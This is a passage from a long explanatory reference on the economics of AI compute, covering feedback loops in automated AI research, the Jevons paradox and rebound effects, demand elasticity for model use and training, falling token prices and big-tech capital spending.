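The elasticity matters most if AI systems can replace human researchers, because a developer could then multiply its researchers far faster than its chips. Whitfill and Wu consider a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which algorithms improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same hardware, so *L* grows along with *A*. If σ is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1, which means that the growing research force outpaces the rising difficulty of new ideas. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute limits research effort, and progress explodes only when φ alone is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find such a high φ implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then have been enough to start an explosion.

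Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a value for σ. In their main model, people and AI systems improve algorithms, and better algorithms make the AI systems more capable. They ask whether this loop can keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or training compute. It can if

*r* · *s* · *c* > 1

Here *r* is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from a sustained 1 per cent increase in research effort. They set it at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second term, *s*, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point of AI capability. The last term, *c*, converts efficiency back into capability. They estimate it at 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a version of Ho and colleagues' benchmark index on a different scale. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional point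 raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Researchers at Anthropic later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, each new point of capability leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to 0.3 of another, and so on, with the gains shrinking towards zero. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be strengthening.

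The 9 per cent is probably too high. It relies on researchers' self-reports and assumes that when people work faster, all of research speeds up, including the experiments. In a survey by METR, the evaluation organisation where Cunningham works, technical workers put their gain at 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be 2 to 4 per cent per point.

The threshold is uncertain too. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses for training as a whole, while research inputs triple, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, below the estimate based on Anthropic's survey. If inputs instead grow tenfold while efficiency triples, the threshold rises to about 32 per cent. On the central figures the loop is too weak, but the evidence doesn't firmly rule out that it is strong enough.

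Several developers published figures on automated research in 2026. All of these are self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues collect them:

- Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared Claude with its researchers at making research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Models from 2025 had done better half the time.
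- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

These figures don't measure how quickly algorithms improve. More code may not mean more discoveries, and a 100-fold increase could be from 0.01 to 1 per cent of research compute, or from 0.5 to 50 per cent. But OpenAI's figure does show that AI systems doing research use compute themselves, on chips that could otherwise run experiments.

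### Whether AI researchers would need fewer experiments

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes two ways better AI can add to research. Developers can run more AI systems on the same chips when the systems are more efficient, and more capable systems can do tasks that only people could do before. The paper leaves bottlenecks in experimental compute to future research, but they could cancel much of the benefit. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers only doubled the research effort.

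Better algorithms do not remove this bottleneck on their own. They make each operation in an experiment more productive, but they do the same for the frontier run that the experiment is meant to predict. Whitfill and Wu note that the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run therefore stays the same.

AI systems doing research might still learn to get more from each experiment. They could spend much longer designing a test than people can, stop failing runs earlier and combine evidence from thousands of small runs. In the frontier-experiments version of the model, better extrapolation has the same effect as more compute. If AI systems could predict a frontier result from runs 10,000 times smaller instead of 1,000 times smaller, the same research budget would allow ten times as many useful experiments. But a one-time improvement would only raise the limit on progress. When the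 inputs are complements, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to keep research from stalling.

The innovations in Barnett's study show that there is plenty of research AI systems could do with little compute, especially where new code must produce the same output as the old but run faster. AI systems also do best on this kind of problem in developers' tests. Cunningham and colleagues report that in recent tests by Anthropic and OpenAI, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but rarely succeeded at complex debugging.

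Progress can run out on problems where ideas take little compute to test. If a chip already runs at half its maximum speed, better code can at most double its speed. If two processes each use half of the training compute and AI systems can improve only one, cutting that one's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts in which AI quickly improves whatever it can test with little compute, and then progress slows. A new network design is harder to test because its value may not be clear until someone trains a large model with it. Unless AI systems become much better at predicting such results, developers with more research compute will be able to test more of these designs, whether people or AI systems propose them.

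## When cheaper training raises the demand for compute

Better algorithms reduce the compute that each task needs, but they can also change how much compute developers and their customers want to buy. Economists have argued about a similar question since 1865, when many people in Britain feared the country's coal would run out. The English economist William Stanley Jevons thought more efficient engines and furnaces would lead Britain to use up its coal faster, while some others thought they would make it last longer.

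In *The Coal Question*, Jevons (1865) called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use of fuel with lower consumption. When a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable and attracts new capital. The price of iron falls, buyers want more of it, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the better design saves. In Scotland, Jevons reported, the coal used per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount while total coal use rose tenfold, which implies that iron output grew more than thirtyfold.

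Efficiency also created new uses. Thomas Savery's early steam engine needed so much coal to raise water that hardly anyone used it, so its total coal consumption was almost zero. Engines became ten to fifteen times as efficient in less than a century, and by 1865 they were draining mines, supplying towns with water and driving factories. Steam ploughs already worked, but it was doubtful whether they were cheaper than horses. Jevons expected the next improvement in engines to make them common.

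Jevons didn't apply the argument to household coal, about a third of total consumption, because he expected most of the coal households saved to stay in the ground. We also can't tell from the Scottish figures how much of the growth came from efficiency, since British industry was expanding for other reasons too. His broader forecast of a ruinous coal shortage was wrong. Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* notes that Britain found other sources of energy before a shortage could ruin its economy. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes called Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

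### The rebound effect in energy

Economists returned to Jevons in the 1970s, when an oil crisis led governments to demand more efficient cars. They call the extra use that follows a gain in efficiency the rebound effect, and they measure it as the share of the expected saving that is lost:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving / potential saving)

*The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kilowatt-hours, but if its owner runs it more and uses up 1 of those 10, the rebound is 10 per cent. If the rebound is above 100 per cent, total use rises, which economists call "backfire" or the Jevons paradox.

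Most estimates for energy are lower than that. Gillingham and his co-authors found little support for backfire, and *Reconsidering the Rebound Effect* gives about 60 per cent as a plausible upper limit on the total effect. Stern is less confident in a later review, *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?* (2020), which cites two studies of whole economies that found a rebound of about 100 per cent. It also cites historical evidence that developing countries use about as much energy per unit of income as rich countries did at the same stage, even though many of the products they buy are far more efficient. But he considers most of the evidence weak, because many studies leave out some of the ways efficiency affects energy use or can't isolate its effect.

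Epoch AI warned in early 2025 that comparing compute with energy can mislead. More efficient irrigation has often increased water use, but more efficient cars have mostly just saved fuel. Neither result is a general economic law, so the energy studies can't settle what will happen to compute. They do show that a prediction of a large rebound needs evidence from the market in question.

### When cheaper answers use more chips

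For running models, the result depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose that better algorithms let a company answer the same questions with 1/*e* of the compute, where *e* is the gain in efficiency. If competition forces the company to pass on the whole saving, the price of an answer also falls to 1/*e*. With an elasticity of ε, customers buy *e*^ε times as many answers. Each answer needs 1/*e* as much compute, so total compute changes by a factor of

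*e*^ε / *e* = *e*^(ε − 1)

For a tenfold gain in efficiency:

| Price elasticity | Price of an answer | Answers bought | Compute used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | One tenth | 32× | 3.2× |
| 1 | One tenth | 10× | 1× |
| 0.5 | One tenth | 3.2× | 0.32× |

If the price of compute stays the same, spending on it changes by the same factor as the amount used. Better algorithms increase the demand for chips when the elasticity is above 1 and reduce it when the elasticity is below 1.

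On the day that Nvidia's shares fell, Satya Nadella posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient and accessible. But use can rise without raising the demand for chips. It rises in every row of the table, including the one in which demand for chips falls by two thirds. Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* also separates the two, concluding that the number of chips in use could go up or down. It also notes that Microsoft had invested tens of billions of dollars in AI infrastructure, which gave Nadella a reason to reassure investors.

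Sceptics doubt that demand is elastic enough for cheaper training to raise total compute use. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) calls the required response questionable and points out that the Jevons paradox doesn't apply to every good. Existing estimates of elasticity don't settle the matter, since those collected for rented cloud computing in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) range from about 0.5 to 1.2.

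Elasticity could be higher for AI because customers can change how they use it as well as how often. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) distinguish two responses to a lower price. Customers give AI more tasks, and software developers build systems that use more compute on each task. As tokens get cheaper, a program that might have asked a model one question and accepted the answer can instead have it plan, call other software, check the result and try again.

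The two parts add up. In an invented example, the number of tasks has an elasticity of 0.6 and the number of tokens per task has an elasticity of 0.7. Neither alone would raise compute use, but together they make 1.3. A tenfold price cut would then lead to about four times as many tasks and five times as many tokens per task, and compute use would double. Zhang and Zhang show that spending on compute rises if developers respond strongly enough, but this result isn't evidence that they do. The paper's simulations use parameters that the researchers chose themselves.

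### How much compute a developer should train with

Training requires a different calculation, because a developer pays for a run once and chooses its size. The derivation that follows is this reference's own working, not a published result. Suppose that a model trained with effective compute *e* · *C* is worth *V*(*e* · *C*) to its developer, where *C* is physical compute and each unit of it costs *p*. The developer chooses *C* to maximise

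*V*(*e* · *C*) − *p* · *C*

It should keep adding compute until the next unit is worth exactly what it costs:

*e* · *V*′(*e* · *C*) = *p*

Here *V*′ is the value of one more unit of effective compute. Better algorithms have two opposing effects on the left-hand side. Each physical operation provides more effective compute, which raises *e*. But the developer also gets more effective compute from the same budget, so another unit is usually worth less, which lowers *V*′. The best budget rises only if the first effect is larger.

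If value is a power of effective compute with an exponent *b* between 0 and 1, solving the equation shows that the chosen compute grows by a factor of *e*^(*b*/(1 − *b*)). If value grows with the logarithm of effective compute, the two effects cancel and the budget stays the same. If value depends only on reducible loss, with the exponent of 0.155 from the Chinchilla results, the chosen compute changes by a factor of *e*^(−0.155/1.155). For a tenfold gain in efficiency:

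| How the model's value grows | Physical compute chosen | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| As a power of effective compute, *b* = 0.5 | 10× | 100× |
| As a power of effective compute, *b* = 0.25 | 2.2× | 22× |
| With the logarithm of effective compute | 1× | 10× |
| In proportion to the fall in reducible loss | 0.73× | 7.3× |

In the last row, the developer cuts its compute by about 27 per cent and still reduces its model's reducible loss by 27 per cent. Keeping its old budget would have reduced the loss by 30 per cent, but the difference isn't worth the price of the additional chips. If a lower loss were all that mattered, the scaling laws for loss would therefore imply a modest fall in the demand for training compute rather than the Jevons paradox.

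The result depends heavily on how much more customers would pay for a more capable model. On the benchmark index that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points, and each 0.19 points doubles the length of the tasks that models can complete. Ten times the effective compute would therefore make those tasks about four times as long. If a model's value rose in proportion to task length, *b* would be about 0.6, and a tenfold gain in efficiency would raise the best training budget nearly fortyfold. If value rose with the square root of task length, the budget would rise less than threefold. If each doubling of task length added the same amount of value, the budget wouldn't change. These figures combine uncertain estimates.

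Energy economics has a close parallel. Stern describes a growth model by the economist Harry Saunders in which the short-run rebound is

σ / (1 − *S*)

where *S* is energy's share of costs and σ measures how easily other inputs can substitute for energy. When σ is 1 and the share is *b*, the rebound is 1/(1 − *b*), and energy use grows by the same factor of *e*^(*b*/(1 − *b*)). With σ at 0.7 and a cost share of 10 per cent, the rebound is only 78 per cent and energy use falls. An earlier review that Stern cites complained that arguments for backfire often relied on simple and restrictive models of this kind. The same objection applies to training, because a power function with a positive *b* guarantees that demand will rise before anyone has looked at the market.

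A method that saves more in larger runs gives a developer another reason to train at a larger scale. The MIT experiments on transformers and LSTMs implied that the gain grows as compute to the power of 0.39. In the logarithmic case, where an equal gain at every scale leaves the budget unchanged, a gain that grows this way would raise the budget by 39 per cent. A method that saves more in smaller runs has the opposite effect.

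### When nobody can buy more chips

Both derivations assume that buyers can get as much compute as they want at a fixed price. But new chip factories, data centres and power connections can take years to build. If the supply of compute is fixed, better algorithms change its price rather than the total amount in use.

The demand for compute to run models is proportional to *p*^(−ε) · *e*^(ε − 1), where *p* is the price of compute, *e* is the gain in efficiency and ε is the elasticity of demand. For the quantity demanded to stay the same, the price must change by a factor of *e*^((ε − 1)/ε). After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the price rises about 2.2-fold if the elasticity is 1.5, stays the same if it is 1, and falls to a tenth if it is 0.5. For training, the same gain raises the price a developer will pay for the same compute 3.2-fold if value follows a power function with *b* = 0.5, but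 lowers it by 30 per cent if only reducible loss matters.

During a shortage, the Jevons effect can therefore be hidden in chip sales. Chip-makers might sell the same number of chips with or without better algorithms, but with better algorithms, their profits and the rents for compute are much higher. Higher prices also affect other uses of compute. If customers want many more answers from AI models, for example, the price of compute rises, and a developer with a fixed budget can't train as large a model. When supply can expand a little, both the price and the quantity sold rise.

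### Amodei's case for spending the savings

Amodei describes progress in algorithms as "shifting the curve". In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. A method that doubles efficiency would let a developer reach 40 per cent for $5 million and 60 per cent for $50 million. He says that every frontier company regularly finds efficiency gains, frequently of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold.

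He argues that developers put all of these savings into training smarter models, because greater intelligence is so valuable that only their finances limit how much they spend. He thinks people who expect demand for compute to fall imagine AI as a product of constant quality, which developers will make with fewer chips once training becomes cheaper.

This is a good reason to doubt that training budgets will collapse, but it doesn't show that efficiency makes them grow. In Amodei's illustration, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points to the share of tasks a model solves, so that share grows with the logarithm of spending. If a model's value were proportional to the share of tasks it solved, the best budget would stay the same after a gain in efficiency. At one point Amodei describes this outcome, with developers making smarter models for the cost they had originally planned,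 but elsewhere he says that efficiency typically leads them to spend more.

High value alone doesn't justify that stronger claim. In the logarithmic case, a developer whose model is worth twice as much at every level of performance will buy twice as much compute, but it won't buy more when its algorithms improve. It will do that only if value rises faster than the share of tasks solved. Amodei evidently thinks value does, since he suggests that ten times the compute may correspond to the difference between an undergraduate and someone with a PhD. Value plausibly rises this way in work where one mistake spoils the result. A system that completes a project correctly 95 per cent of the time may be worth far more than one that manages 60 per cent and needs someone to check everything.

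His remark about finances fits a more extreme case. If *b* is 1 or more, returns don't diminish, and once a run is large enough to pay for itself, making it larger is always more profitable, so the developer spends whatever it can raise. Better algorithms don't change that budget directly, but investors may provide more money if the next model is more impressive. Epoch AI suggests that better algorithms could be crucial to further funding.

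Competition might also keep spending high. Zhang and Zhang assume that a model's value depends on how it compares with rival models. With their chosen parameters, a company that stops improving its model loses nearly 30 per cent of the model's value each year if the frontier advances by 10 per cent a year. This explains why a company might spend what it saves from better algorithms on more training, but not why better algorithms would raise its total spending. In the simplest kind of contest, where developers divide a fixed market according to the ratio of their effective compute, a gain that everyone shares doesn't change the ratio, so each developer's best budget stays the same.

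In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Amodei said that the trend towards spending more on better models had outweighed the fall in costs. Epoch AI similarly observes that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold over the past decade while algorithms improved rapidly. Better algorithms therefore don't always reduce spending, but this evidence doesn't show how much they contributed to the increase, because developers also learned in those years that larger models worked and found investors willing to pay for them.

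### Replacing labour

Epoch AI identifies two ways in which better algorithms could increase spending on compute. In the first, the performance effect, a given budget produces a better model, which Epoch AI expects to make larger training runs more lucrative. Scaling laws support the prediction of a better model, but whether a larger run becomes more worthwhile depends on the shape of *V*. The performance effect is separate from the access effect, in which cheaper training lets more developers reach a given level of performance.

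The second is substitution. Cheaper and better AI can take over work that companies now pay for in other ways, especially human labour. Epoch AI asks whether AI is a gross substitute for other goods, so that a lower price raises its share of total spending, or a gross complement, so that a lower price reduces that share. AI that can do a whole job is likely to be a substitute, because a company can move money from wages to computing. AI that helps with only part of a job may be a complement, because once that part is cheap, most of the cost is in the people and equipment that do the rest.

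When AI gets cheaper, its share of a company's costs rises if the elasticity of substitution between AI and other inputs is above 1, and falls if it is below 1. Suppose that AI makes up 1 per cent of costs and its price falls tenfold. In the standard model with a constant elasticity, AI's share rises to about 9 per cent if the elasticity is 2, and falls to about 0.3 per cent if it is 0.5. While AI is a small part of total spending, this elasticity is nearly the same as the price elasticity of demand, so the test agrees with the one for running models.

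Epoch AI expects AI to become a substitute for workers as it learns to do more kinds of work. In early 2025, it estimated that the US spent about 0.6 per cent of GDP on all computing hardware, while about 60 per cent went to workers. It argues that if AI could do every job, companies would redirect wages to compute, and spending on compute could grow a hundredfold relative to the economy.

That figure is better treated as a possible scale than as a forecast. Companies would pay as much for AI as they now pay in wages only if compute remained scarce. If chips were plentiful and could do a job for a hundredth of a worker's salary, competition between suppliers would push the price towards that lower cost. Total spending would then depend on how much more work customers wanted at the new price. Better algorithms make both wage-level spending and lower prices more likely, since they could let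 AI replace workers sooner and with fewer chips per worker.

### When customers have enough

The history of computing is a reason not to assume that the present boom will continue indefinitely. Epoch AI cites a calculation by the economist William Nordhaus that the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. For most of that period, people responded by spending more on computation. Computers were a negligible part of the US economy in 1959 and accounted for about 1 per cent of GDP by 2000. After the dot-com crash, that share started to fall, even though computation continued to get cheaper.

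Epoch AI uses saturation to explain why demand can stop growing. The first mobile phone was worth a lot to its owner, and smartphones gave people a reason to spend more, but a second phone adds little because people can use only one at a time. Planet Money gives the example of food. The share of US workers in agriculture fell from about 40 per cent around 1900 to less than 2 per cent today because farmers became far more productive and people didn't eat much more.

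As AI gets cheaper, spending on compute can rise and then fall in the same market. Suppose that customers would buy 20 units of AI work at $80 each, 50 at $50, 80 at $20 and 95 at $5, and that the whole price pays for compute. As better algorithms reduce the price from $80 to $50, spending on compute rises from $1,600 to $2,500. It then falls to $1,600 at a price of $20 and to $475 at $5. Years of growing demand at high prices may therefore be a poor guide to what will happen once AI is cheap.

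The history of computing is only a partial guide, because the fall in cost came mainly from hardware. When chips become cheaper, people may perform many more operations while spending less, but when algorithms improve and the price of compute stays the same, operations and spending move together. Although spending on computing fell as a share of GDP after 2000, people didn't necessarily do less of it. Spending still grew modestly in absolute terms, so demand didn't collapse.

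*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that reasoning models have no natural saturation point. As long as more compute improves the answer, users can spend it on a longer chain of thought, a wider search or another round of corrections. But they may not be willing to pay for it. In OpenAI's published results for o1, each step up in accuracy required multiplying the compute, and accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent. Someone who wants a recipe or a corrected email will soon have an answer that is good enough, and after that a more efficient model needs fewer chips.

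A better answer to the objection is that cheaper AI makes new kinds of work worthwhile. Jevons expected coal use to keep growing because cheaper power would make steam ploughs and steamships worthwhile, but he excluded household fires from this argument. Cheaper AI may likewise increase demand more for systems that can complete weeks of office work or research than for chatbots that answer everyday questions. If the compute needed for a given task falls by two-thirds each year, the amount of work customers want from AI must triple every year just to keep the demand for chips from falling.

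## What happened to compute spending as AI became cheaper

Since 2023, the cost of getting a given result from an AI model has fallen several-fold a year on most measures. Meanwhile, the largest technology companies have sharply increased their spending on data centres, and the most advanced training runs have become much more expensive. The prices customers pay don't measure the efficiency of training directly, because they also depend on chips, competition and the length of a model's answers. But customers respond to prices, so if greater efficiency leads people to use more AI, it should do so first through lower prices.

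### The price of a given result

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median list price of a million tokens at about $30 in early 2023 and under $0.50 three years later. These medians are not adjusted for model quality, and prices in the dataset range from $0.01 to $150. Stanford's AI Index tracked the price of one fixed level of performance, that of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Across six benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the token price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

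Token prices can mislead, because a reasoning model may cost less per token but more per question. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks. They took the lowest token prices from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used. They then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time, excluding any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one.

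The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90 per cent confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on a mock version of the AIME (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the central estimate was 4.7-fold, based on 13 data points. Its interval includes the possibility that the cost did not fall. With every model included, the estimates for the first two tests dropped to 3.8-fold and 7.0-fold.

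*The Plunging Price of Thought*, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI (2026), also counts tokens but gives a faster rate. For each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, it tracks the cheapest model that can reach that score. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the price of reaching a given score fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In an example from Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, answering 81 per cent of GPQA Diamond questions correctly cost $0.30 a question with one of OpenAI's o3 models in January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

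Costs fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by 66 per cent a quarter (about 75-fold a year). After two years, the decline slowed to 32 per cent a quarter (about fivefold a year). Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first developer to reach a new level can charge a premium until rivals catch up. If so, part of the fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than from needing less compute. They also warn that developers may train specifically for well-known tests, and that real customers don't keep switching to the cheapest model.

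*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures prices across the whole market rather than only those of the cheapest models. It combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores, and estimates that the price per token of a given capability fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. Sellers barely cut the prices of existing models, and the fall came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

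The first version of Zhu's paper, in August, also gave a result for the price per completed task. Zhu withdrew that result in November because the data can't show whether the price rose or fell. The number of tokens each model used came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. For the same reason, Zhu can't test Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold estimate.

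A fall of 40 per cent a year is 1.7-fold, far below 13-fold. The 13-fold figure applies to a customer who wants the same result every year and always switches to the cheapest way of getting it. Zhu's figure is closer to the list prices that an ordinary customer sees, though neither study includes the discounts that large buyers negotiate.

Customers who wanted the best model faced rising costs. Gundlach and colleagues found that running a benchmark on the record-holding model became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, although only a few models set records. This can happen even as AI becomes cheaper. If the price of the same work falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much work, the best score costs ten times more.

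*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a set of 150 questions about analogue circuits, shows the same pattern on a small scale. A score of about 88 per cent costs under $3 and about 95 per cent costs $8, but the last 3.5 points cost another $20. On questions that both older and newer models answered correctly, the median cost of a correct answer fell only from $0.052 to $0.039, and that fall came from cheaper models starting to answer correctly. On any single question, a correct answer typically cost more than before, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell.

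### Spending, tokens and chips

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta put about $410 billion into long-lived assets such as buildings and machines in 2025, by a Financial Times count. In January 2026 they planned to raise this capital spending to at least $640 billion for the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their plans at $720–740 billion by the end of October, and their spending in the third quarter alone at over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Microsoft had just cut its plan by $5 billion, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies, not weak demand.

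Not all of this money is for AI, though most of the third-quarter spending went on chips and data-centre sites. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs, a narrower measure, is rising 3.5-fold a year. Individual runs can depart from this trend, as GPT-5's did.

Use has grown even faster than spending. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) collects several measures of this growth. Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month across its products in May 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, about 330 times as many. Customers using Google's models through its programming interface used 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 and almost 32 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, weekly volume rose from 0.5 trillion to 128 trillion tokens in 20 months.

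Tokens are a poor measure of compute, since a small model needs far fewer operations per token than a large one. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, much more slowly than any of Dubach's token counts. Either the average token takes less compute than it used to, or the services in those counts are growing faster than the rest of the market.

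Chips now deliver more performance per dollar. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar, or about 1.5-fold a year. Rental prices would be more useful for tracking demand, because they can change from month to month as customers compete for the same chips. But DeepSeek and Epoch AI assumed the rental prices in their cost estimates, so those prices can't show a trend.

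| Series | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a fixed benchmark score | April 2024 to November 2025 | Down about 5- to 10-fold a year | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Cost of a fixed benchmark score, cheapest model | Since 2023 | Down about 13-fold a year | Emberson and Roodman, in Hindustan Times |
| List price per token at a fixed capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | Down about 40% a year | Zhu |
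| Cost of running the best model on a benchmark | April 2024 to November 2025 | Up 3- to 18-fold a year | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Cost of frontier training runs | Since 2020 | Up about 3.5-fold a year | Epoch AI |
| Capital spending by four companies | 2025 to 2026 (planned) | From $410 billion to $720–740 billion | Financial Times; Fitzgerald |
| Tokens across all Google products | May 2024 to May 2026 | Up 330-fold in two years | Dubach |
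| Tokens through Google's programming interface | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | Up 4.6-fold | Dubach |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | Trend as of November 2026 | Up about 2.5-fold a year | Epoch AI |
| Rent of an H100 or H800 | 2024 to 2025 | $1.50 to $3 an hour, assumed; no trend | DeepSeek; Epoch AI |

### How strongly demand responds to price

Better algorithms raise the compute used to run models only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), by Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin, Nadav Tadelis and Sida Peng, gives the most direct estimate, using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. They found short-run elasticities "just above one", which they say leaves "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects" (quoted in Dubach). With an elasticity of 1.1, for example, a tenfold price cut would raise spending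 by only 26 per cent.

Dubach illustrates an elasticity of one with a bank that has $2 million for AI contract review. If the price falls tenfold, the bank can review ten times as many contracts, but the manager is unlikely to persuade the finance department to raise the budget for a product that has become cheaper. The seller therefore sells ten times as many tokens for the same revenue.

A short-run estimate misses much of the possible effect of a lasting price cut. Customers need time to redesign their software to call a model hundreds of times per task, the response that Zhang and Zhang modeled. The long-run elasticity could therefore be well above 1. But when one model on a marketplace gets cheaper, some of its new customers come from competing models. If the estimate includes that switching, it overstates how much total demand for AI responds to price.

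The growth in token volumes isn't enough to determine how strongly demand responds to price. Use of Google's API rose 4.6-fold in a year. Assuming nothing else changed, the implied elasticity is about 0.7 if the relevant price fell tenfold, about 0.95 if it fell fivefold, and about 3 if it fell at Zhu's rate of 40 per cent a year. Dubach points out that Google doesn't sell its tokens at the price of a fixed capability, so the tenfold and fivefold falls may be the wrong ones to use. But models also learned to do new jobs and more companies tried them, which would have increased use even at constant prices.

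Companies also concentrate their spending on the more expensive models. According to figures Dubach takes from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, companies run 19 per cent of their tokens on open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) but spend only 4 per cent of their money on them. The average open-weight token therefore costs them less than a fifth as much as other tokens. If most of the money goes to the newest models, the falling price of last year's capability has little direct effect on revenue.

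### What explains the rise in spending

Better algorithms don't necessarily reduce spending on compute, but that doesn't mean they caused it to rise. Spending might have grown just as fast without the efficiency gains, or even faster if companies had needed more chips to build the same products.

The training-cost trend could fit either view. In the earlier model of a developer choosing the size of a run, the best budget stays the same as efficiency improves if an AI model's value grows with the logarithm of effective compute. If value instead grows as effective compute to the power of 0.53, an exponent nobody has measured, a threefold annual gain in efficiency raises the best budget about 3.5-fold a year, which matches the whole observed trend.

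Spending plans in 2026 suggest that falling token prices weren't the only reason spending rose. Between January and July, the four companies raised their plans for the year by at least $80 billion, even though Zhu's index of quality-adjusted prices didn't fall. However, the index is uncertain over such a short period, and the companies may have been planning for later price falls.

Expected revenue and competition are probably among the other causes. Data centres take years to build, so companies base their orders on what they think customers will buy later. A company may also prefer building too much to losing customers to a competitor.

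New training methods also made compute more useful. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. These methods are hard to classify because they saved pre-training compute but also gave developers a reason to buy more chips for reinforcement learning and longer answers. If they count as better algorithms, some algorithms did increase spending, but by creating a new use for compute rather than making the old use cheaper.

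Companies could act on these plans only as far as they could finance them. According to a Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, the four companies invested $257 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and took in $402 billion in cash from their operations. A year later they invested $497 billion and took in $498 billion. Their existing businesses could therefore have paid for nearly all of the increase, and Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares. Borrowing has also become more important. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that these four and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the same nine months.

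Better evidence could separate these causes. Sellers could randomly offer some customers lower prices and track their total spending for a year or more to estimate a long-run elasticity. Planning documents might show whether developers enlarged a training run after finding a more efficient method or had already settled on the larger budget. If rivalry were the main cause, companies would raise their planned spending after a competitor's announcement even when their own orders hadn't changed. If cheap finance were the main cause, spending would fall quickly when borrowing costs rose or share prices dropped.

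Chip rental prices could help test the Jevons argument if researchers could match them to particular discoveries. A rise soon after an unexpected efficiency gain, while the supply of chips was fixed, would support the argument. Expected revenue and competition also push rental prices up, so a general rise over several years would not be evidence for it. DeepSeek's release of V3 and R1 came close to such a test because it was a surprise, but every large developer could read the papers at once, which left no comparison group that had to work without the new methods.

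### Whether revenue will cover the investment

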